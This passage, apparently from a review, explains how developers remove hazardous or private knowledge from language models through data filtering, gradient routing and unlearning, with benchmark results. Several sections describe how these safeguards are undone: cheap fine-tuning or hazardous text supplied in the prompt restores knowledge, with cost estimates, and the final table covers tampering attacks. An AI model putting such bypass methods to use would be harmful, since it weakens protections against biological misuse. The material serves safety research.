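# Who can choose retraining, distillation or unlearning to remove knowledge from a language model

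## Removing knowledge from a language model and what a developer needs for it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a private person's details, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They can train a new model on data without the unwanted material, alter the existing model's weights, or alter the existing model and then train a new one to copy it. Few developers can do all three, because each method has different requirements.

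In pretraining, a language model predicts trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from this stage. Post-training then uses far less material, chosen more carefully, such as example requests with good answers and human judgements of which answer is better. It makes the model follow instructions and decline some of them. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a narrower dataset. Anyone with the weights can do it, and some companies sell it as a service to customers who have no access to the weights.

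A sentence in the training data moves a great many of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other sentences move the same weights, so it can't be deleted from them like a database row, which sits in one place. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can search the training set and delete documents from it, but that no one can cleanly find a given document in the weights and cut it out. Some researchers have tried to locate the relevant weights first. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge. This is evidence against being able to remove knowledge with a small, exact edit, though it doesn't prove that knowledge has no location.

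### Removing records and removing a capability

The word "unlearning" covers two goals, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have conflated them. The first is record removal, which means removing the influence of particular items in the training data. The second is capability removal, which means removing an ability or a whole body of knowledge, of which the given items are only samples. The paper proposes calling record removal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for capability removal. People commonly use "unlearning" more loosely, for almost any change to a trained model that makes it lose something.

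Let D be the training data, A the training procedure and S the forget set, the examples that represent what the model should lose. Record removal succeeds if the treated model matches A(D∖S), a model trained on all of D except S. For capability removal, Triantafillou and colleagues instead compare the treated model with A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example of the capability in the training data, including those outside the forget set. They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. A model trained without those three items gets the star wrong, because the data contained few other stars, but still classifies circles correctly, because many other circles remain. Removing the two circles therefore does not remove the ability to recognise circles.

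"Matches" also has a standard definition for records. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any set R of possible weights, the probability that the treated model lands in R may be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model lands there, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure produced the model.

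A woman might ask a company to erase her data under the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, though how far that right applies to trained models is disputed. To make its model match one trained without her records, the company has to know which documents those are; a description of her is not enough. The treated model should still answer any question about her that a model trained without her records would answer correctly, from other people's documents or by generalising. A record may have had no effect of its own on the model, in which case the company should leave the model unchanged.

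Removing knowledge of hazardous biology is different because a developer doesn't have to show that the model was trained on the texts in the forget set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides an unlearning method, collections of relevant papers to use as forget sets, and 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the papers with generated text. Given a domain name such as "biosecurity", a commercial model generated ten subdomains, then 800 bullet points for readers from elementary school to PhD level, then 4,000 textbook-style chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on such texts, then reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy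 on the biology questions from 67.5% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Using the experts' collection of papers gave the same 30.9%.

So sample texts can be enough to start from, though the results were less consistent than that one figure suggests. On Llama 3, the generated text lowered accuracy from 71.0% to only 49.2%, while the experts' set lowered it to 27.8%. On the Harry Potter novels, generated textbooks worked better than excerpts from the books. That would make no sense if the goal were to remove those excerpts as records. Using outside texts is now common practice. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) both use the WMDP documents as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers who work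 on large pretrained models often do not know the training set at all, and that their forget sets may not overlap with it.

Confusing the two goals causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed to remove records failed badly when researchers had found only some of the bad records. The two goals also need different tests. A tester can check record removal with a membership inference attack, which estimates whether a given item was in the training data. A model can pass that test for every item in the forget set and still have the capability.

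A capability counts as removed only under a stricter test, in which the model cannot perform the task even after some fine-tuning, since an adversary with access to the weights would certainly try that. A relearning test fine-tunes the treated model on the removal target and measures how fast the knowledge returns. If it returns after little fine-tuning, the treatment achieved only suppression, meaning that the knowledge no longer showed in the outputs but was still recoverable. Multiple-choice scores cannot distinguish suppression from removal, which is a reason to read the figures for Mistral and Llama 3 with some caution.

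Even deciding what to remove becomes hard when a capability is very broad. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to cases where a well-defined part of the training data contains the concept.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that even with narrower capabilities, researchers struggle to define the capability exactly, remove it without damaging something else, and identify the training data that produced it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that a dangerous ability can emerge from combining individually harmless pieces of knowledge, which a forget set of dangerous documents would not contain.

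### Three strategies and the model that serves as their yardstick

Retraining means training a model from random weights on data from which the developer has filtered out documents or passages about the removal target. Text that the filter caught cannot have influenced the new weights, but the developer loses all the training that went into the old model. Some variants save compute by retraining only part of a model, but as Bogen and colleagues explain, they depend on a special training procedure from the start. Nobody can apply them afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B, whose developer did not train it that way.

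Unlearning means changing the weights of an already trained model so that it loses the removal target. Most methods fine-tune the model with two opposed objectives. One makes the model worse on the forget set, in the simplest case by reversing the usual training step, and the other keeps its performance steady on the retain set. Unlearning is faster than retraining, but the knowledge often comes back after further fine-tuning.

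Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To use it for removal, a developer first makes the teacher unlearn the target knowledge and then trains a student on the teacher's outputs. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so if unlearning left remnants that do not show in the teacher's outputs, there is reason to hope that the student will not acquire them.

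The standard of comparison for all of these methods is a model trained from scratch without the target, which the literature often calls the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues rightly keep the quotation marks, because someone has to decide what "without the target" covers. A developer who wants to remove Spider-Man from an image model can drop every copyrighted picture of him found in the training data, but must also decide whether to drop photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Bogen and colleagues give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, which can still draw Mickey because he appears in personal photographs in its training data.

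The effect of unlearning can depend on the order of a model's earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran an identical unlearning procedure on one of the datasets. The models diverged, and the damage to their accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% with the order of training. For a simplified linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap in predictions between two such models eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. The result covers methods that use only the data to be forgotten, and methods that also use retained data may avoid the problem. Still, someone who downloads a model rarely knows the order of its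 training stages, and so cannot tell how far from a retrained model a given procedure will leave it.

### What an actor must hold

Which strategies an actor can use depends on four resources. The first is the training data, in a form that the actor can search and filter. The second is the weights, meaning the file of numbers itself and not just permission to send the model questions. The third is compute, which is the hardware and money for the training run. The fourth is control over all copies, which is the power to replace or withdraw every untreated version of the model.

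The last of these is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with machine learning. Treating a model does not change the old copies that other people hold. In its account of removal requests, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) separates the copies that a request covers from the copies that the operator can change and inspect. It also notes that an outside party's acknowledgement of a request does not verify that the party removed anything.

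| Strategy | Training data | Weights | Compute | Control over all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | Yes, the full corpus | No | Most | Yes, once an untreated version is out |
| Unlearning | Only the records, for record removal; sample texts can do for a capability | Yes | Least | Yes, once an untreated version is out |
| Distillation from an unlearned model | As for unlearning, plus text on which the student copies the teacher | Yes, the teacher's | In between | Yes, once an untreated version is out |

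A lab that hosts its models keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access to the models through an app or a programming interface. It normally has all four resources. Li and colleagues saw hosted models as the natural setting for unlearning, because the provider can apply it before serving a model and again if a customer's fine-tuning has restored hazardous knowledge.

A developer of open-weight models, such as Meta with Llama, publishes the weights for anyone to download. Before the release, it is in much the same position as a lab that hosts its models. Afterwards, it still has the data and the compute, but it cannot replace the copies others have made.

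A downstream fine-tuner further trains a model that another party pretrained. It has the weights and control over its own copies, but it usually lacks the original training data and seldom has the compute to pretrain a comparable model. A deployer without weights offers a product built on someone else's hosted model and has none of these four things. It can write instructions into the prompt or filter inputs and outputs, but neither changes the model.

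Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, observe that regulators, business customers, product teams and end users mostly have no access to the training data. They therefore cannot identify the items they want removed and can only describe the knowledge or ability that the model should not have. This seems right, except that a person who supplied a document can name it without seeing the rest of the training data. That person still depends on the developer to find out whether the document was included and to act on the answer.

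Tan and Gong give the example of a car maker that has retired a sedan and wants it removed from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The engineer cannot see CLIP's training data, so they collect photographs of the car as a substitute. Tan and Gong tried the same approach on dog breeds. Their method cut the model's accuracy on the chosen breeds by about 98% with 200 photographs per breed, and by 70% with ten. When they tested on a different collection of pet photographs, the cut was only 27%. Much of what the model had lost was the ability to recognise breeds in pictures like the ones in the forget set. Text may behave differently from images, but the gap is large enough to be a concern for any developer who has to work from samples.

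Descriptions also leave room for dispute, unlike lists of records. Tan and Gong ask whether a customer's request to remove a public figure extends to that person's works, or to the events they took part in. Often the customer has not decided, so the engineer who builds the forget set ends up deciding.

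## Filtering the data before a new model is trained

To filter training data, an engineer has to turn a description such as "knowledge that helps with biological weapons" into a rule that a program can apply to hundreds of millions of documents. The rule affects only models that have not started training. If a developer deletes a virology paper from the corpus today, the weights of last year's model do not change, and only retraining will produce a model that the paper never influenced.

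Filtering pretraining data is open only to actors who have a corpus and can pretrain on it. A downstream fine-tuner can filter their own fine-tuning text, which keeps them from adding hazardous knowledge but doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining. Getting a corpus is the easier part, because several large ones are public. But an outsider who trains on a filtered public corpus gets a new model, usually a weak one, rather than a cleaned version of an existing model such as Llama. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI about its own filtering experiment, says that few people had studied the question in public because pretraining costs too much for most academics, and the companies that can afford it have commercial and legal reasons to keep the details private.

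Developers also filter web text for quality, which is easy to confuse with filtering for hazards. A quality filter removes spam and gibberish because they make the model worse, but it would keep a careful virology paper that a hazard filter would remove for making the model better at something unwanted. Quality filtering may therefore increase hazardous knowledge. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed models with some medical knowledge to remove, and found that models trained on an ordinary web corpus did poorly on medical questions. They switched to a version of the corpus selected for educational text. Readers learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered the data" unless the developer also specifies what the filter was meant to remove.

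### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for the kind of biology that the WMDP questions test. The first stage checks every document against a list of terms. To make the list, they had the language model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set, pick out scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text, and check each term again for relevance to biological risk. They then removed terms that are common throughout biology, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The first stage keeps any document with fewer than two of the terms, which is about 91.6% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

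The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small model that classifies text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. Since nearly all the hazardous examples were scientific papers, they had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would also detect the content in other forms. The classifier rejects a document if any part of it scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, the two stages removed about 5% of the documents in the final part of training, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%.

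They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion contained more science and more examples of instructions. The "strong" filter drops everything the word list catches without using the classifier, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the later ones. The "weak" filter uses the word list alone on the first 500 billion tokens and both the word list and the classifier on the last 50 billion. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones went through a little of their data twice.

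The standard WMDP questions are a poor test because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test in which the model does not see the options, and a program compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both the reduced question set and the second test. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects.

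| Filter on the first 500 billion tokens | Filter on the last 50 billion | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list (strong) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list (weak) | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

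The filtered models score at or near chance when the answer options are hidden and about ten points above chance when they are shown, though part of that margin may be skill at guessing.

Removing a twelfth of the documents reduced general ability very little. The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, and the weak filter left it almost unchanged. The rise in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where the weak filter's model gained seven points. The models are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP questions. Standard benchmarks could also miss damage in areas they do not cover.

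### How well the filtering held

To test relearning, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. These papers include the ones experts used to write the questions, so an attacker could hardly find better material. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models improved but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model.

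O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains an existing model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text and preserve them on other text, and with a variant that adds adversarial training. Before any tampering, both did about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the answer options were visible. Both quickly lost their effect under fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazard scores. Someone who fine-tunes a circuit-broken model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

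Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps does not take much computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run needs about ten hours on a single H200, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, and costs around $50. They describe this as reversing the safeguard for under $100. That is a slight overstatement, since the filtered models had not fully caught up when the run ended, but a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. O'Brien and colleagues concede that such fine-tuning is cheap, but argue that the real obstacle is data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. This argument is reasonable for knowledge that takes experts to assemble, but much weaker for anything an attacker can download.

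Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it, because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An open-weight model connected to a search engine has this weakness, though a person who can find the text can also read it without the model. A lab that hosts its model can make use of the weakness by giving only vetted users access to a database of hazardous biology.

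O'Brien and colleagues also mixed falsified biology papers into the last part of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one that was only ignorant. The falsified papers brought no clear benefit over filtering, and training on them often raised the hazard scores, possibly because even false biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

### What the filter costs to run

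Training one Deep Ignorance model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and the full two-stage filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. About half of the filter's compute was used to generate synthetic documents for training the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The compute needed to run the classifier depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model that will train on them, so the percentage should fall for larger models. Using the word list alone takes almost no compute, because ordinary processors can search for strings.

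The filter looks more demanding when measured in machine time. O'Brien and colleagues ran it for about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, a slightly older Nvidia processor. That is 2,880 processor-hours, or 18% of the roughly 15,632 used to train a model. At the speed they reached in training, the H100s could have done about 75 times as many operations in that time as the classifier needed to process the documents. They probably spent most of the time waiting for data or running far below capacity, and better engineering could recover much of it. Still, a developer who rents processors by the hour should budget for something closer to 18% than to 0.83%. One pass serves every model later trained on the same corpus, and even at 18%, filtering costs much less than training.

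### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A long article on hospital funding may contain two sentences on how to dose a drug, and the filter has to either drop the article or let those sentences through. Even small fragments can matter, as GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject.

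To find medical tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They chose about 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one. Processing a whole corpus this way would take far too much computation, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier, with 224 million parameters, to label the rest.

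They tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. They trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to the model's performance on medicine, token filtering consistently did less damage to its performance on biology than document filtering.

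The best-known result is a "compute slowdown" of 7,000 for models with 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown is C / C₀(L), where C is the compute used to train the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token), and C₀(L) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. So the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 at the same size, and both slowdowns grew with model size. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the figure of 7,000 presumably depends on extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest of them, which makes it less trustworthy than the direction of the result.

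Rathi and Radford also measured how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, which the slowdown does not show, by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. Compared with a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, the 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal, three times as many after loss masking and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The last figure is far below the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in subject, model size, comparison method and measure, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that filtering documents does not reliably give a tenfold advantage.

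Other tests supported the finding that little medical knowledge remained. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored around chance. When asked to answer health questions in their own words, they produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly on biology questions but not on other subjects.

### Protein models, where the missing data are public

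A protein language model learns to predict amino acids in proteins much as an ordinary language model learns to predict words. Scientists use these models to design proteins or estimate the effects of mutations, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights, and filtering the training data has been the usual safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues describe two released models whose data was filtered. The developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins, and the model became much worse at predicting mutation effects in viruses while losing little ability elsewhere.

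Another team has since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities (those useful for both research and harm). But no one can tell how much of the filter's effect this fine-tuning reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison using a different family of models, ESM-2. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and found that filtering removed more from larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. In one test, they compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

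The protection was uneven across virus families. Most of the drop in performance on viral mutations came from the retroviruses, while performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data for non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations, unlike the harmless fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. The cost of full recovery rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But viral sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not struggle to find the data. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that releasing a model of this kind may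 also require controlling access to the model or the data. A developer can control access to the model only before releasing it, and usually cannot control access to the data.

### Confining a topic to weights that the developer can delete

With ordinary filtering, a developer has to train two models to offer one with virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and one without it to everyone else. Gradient routing is meant to produce both from one training run. The developer trains on all the data but directs what the model learns about a chosen topic into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights to make the restricted version.

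Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version SGTM, for Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer of the network, they reserve a small part for the topic, in one case 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads. Training then depends on the label of the text:

- On text labelled as belonging to the topic, the whole network makes the prediction, but the training program updates only the reserved weights.
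- On text labelled with confidence as harmless, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method has an advantage over filtering because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, text on the topic mostly changes those weights even when nobody has labelled it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of what a filter would have let through.

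They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than filtering did. The SGTM model took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU took 13 million. SGTM needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

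Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several topics at once with a method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). For each topic, they add a module, a small group of new neurons in every layer, which can later be deleted to remove that topic from the model. On virology text, the model predicts with both its general weights and its virology module. The training program updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes altogether. On general text, the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are kept later.

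The main GRAM experiment used a model of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting different modules from this model matched the results of five models trained on differently filtered data, so one training run could replace five. Fine-tuning on the removed topics restored little more performance than it did in filtered models, whereas a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, returned almost to its original level. Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. Relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, the gap between kept and removed topics widened as models grew, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones.

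GRAM also remained effective when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. When filtering, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the model was trained on much of the hazardous material. With GRAM, they kept every module switched on for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still learned most of the topic. Deleting that module then removed considerably more knowledge of the topic than filtering had. But they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

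A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM in the main experiment. The developer trains one model on filtered data, then adds each hazardous topic by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the base model stays fixed. GRAM did better when labels were missing and when several topics were switched on together, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the paper on GRAM, states that these benefits need further study. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

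Neither method lets more actors remove knowledge. Both need a corpus, at least some labels and a full pretraining run, and nobody can apply them to a model that someone else has already trained. They mainly help developers who can afford one large run but not several. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the part that holds the hazardous knowledge first, because anyone who downloads that part can use it.

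### Errors, entangled subjects and bad habits

All these methods depend on labels, which are hard to get right. On a test set that included web pages, the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. EleutherAI took filtering's small effect on general ability as a sign that removing too little is a more common danger than removing too much. Rathi and Radford found the same kind of asymmetry when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier was accurate to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold to discard more text, and a large enough model will learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from what remains. But the more text Rathi and Radford discarded, the worse their models became at everything.

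It is unclear whether filtering will keep getting more effective as models grow. In experiments that compared models of several sizes, on text and on proteins, filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest had only 5 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, a filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents will let through enough to teach the model once the corpus is large.

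Better labels would not solve the problem of overlapping subjects. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter removed more biology than the filter for biology alone, but it also made the model worse at medicine and chemistry. Even the narrower filter did some harm in those subjects, because articles on biology help a model predict articles on medicine. Roland and colleagues suggest that virology and general biology may be too closely related to separate cleanly, in which case filtering and GRAM would both fail for the same reason. The developer would then have to decide how much useful biology to give up, and the acceptable loss would be much smaller for a medical research model than for a general chatbot.

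Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these model families and found that filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, and a model cannot work it out without them. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and the words for it are common in ordinary text.

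A model trained without a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but in Rathi and Radford's experiments this depended on how the data was filtered. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the rest. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising toxicity in words it has seen many times. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wants a model to discuss neurology but decline questions on infectious disease would have to leave at least some medicine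 in the training data.

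## Unlearning in weights that already exist

Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to make it unlearn, even if someone else trained it. A hospital that has downloaded Llama can't filter Meta's training data, but it can fine-tune the model until it stops answering questions on a chosen subject. This takes a few thousand short texts and little computing. Most tests since 2024 suggest that the knowledge usually remains in the model afterwards.

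### What the methods minimise

Most unlearning methods train the model to minimise the sum of two opposed objectives, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. Xu and colleagues point out that someone without the retained training data has to find a substitute or leave out the retain objective.

In the formulas below, π(x) is the probability the model assigns to a text x, π₀(x) is the probability the untreated model assigns to it, and avg_F and avg_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

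Gradient difference minimises

avg_F[log π(x)] − λ · avg_R[log π(x)]

The first term is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, so each step makes the forget texts less probable. Using this term alone is called gradient ascent. The second term is ordinary training on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. The method needs only the two sets of text. Because log π(x) has no lower limit, training can always reduce the loss further by making the forget texts less probable, which may wreck unrelated abilities. Ren and colleagues describe gradient ascent as highly sensitive to its settings. A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set, which requires a frozen copy of that model.

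MaxEnt (maximum entropy) minimises

avg_F[KL(p ‖ U)] − λ · avg_R[log π(x)]

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. Ideally, the model would give every next token the same probability on the forget set. The first term can't fall below zero, so training has a natural stopping point. But when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared methods on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, both gradient ascent and MaxEnt with a retain term brought accuracy on the WMDP questions close to guessing but substantially lowered MMLU scores.

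RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations inside the model. It minimises

avg_F[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + α · avg_R[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

where h(x) is the activation vector at one chosen layer, h₀(x) is the same vector in the untreated model, u is a random direction that stays the same throughout, c sets the vector's length, and α weights the second term. On forget texts, the activations move towards a meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers with little to work with. On the retain set, they stay close to where they were. RMU needs both sets and a frozen copy.

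Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, minimises

−(2/β) · avg_F[log σ(−β · log(π(x)/π₀(x)))]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive setting. Differentiating this gives a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2σ(β · log(π(x)/π₀(x))). The multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the text becomes less probable. Take a passage of 100 tokens and β = 0.1. Once each token is on average 40% less probable than in the untreated model, the multiplier is about 0.01, and training has almost stopped acting on that passage. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. It needs a forget set and a frozen copy, and developers often add a retain term. A variant called SimNPO adjusts for the length of the text instead and needs no frozen copy.

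The frozen copy is a minor obstacle, since anyone with the weights already has one. The texts don't change during training, so someone short of memory can run the frozen copy over them once and store the results. A suitable forget set is the hardest item on the list to get.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Doubts about these methods began with results like the 2024 one cited in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025). RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%.

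In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they used 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology papers as material to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as material to keep, none longer than 512 tokens. They saved eight versions of the model during each run and reported the one that best balanced losing hazardous knowledge with keeping general ability. They tried five attacks that search for prompts that draw out the hazardous knowledge and six that tamper with the model by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights or disturbing its activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

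In the table, MT-Bench is a score out of ten for longer written answers. ELM is a method for erasing a concept from a model, rerouting is the technique behind circuit breaking, and TAR is a method designed to resist tampering.

| Method | Hazard questions | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
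| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
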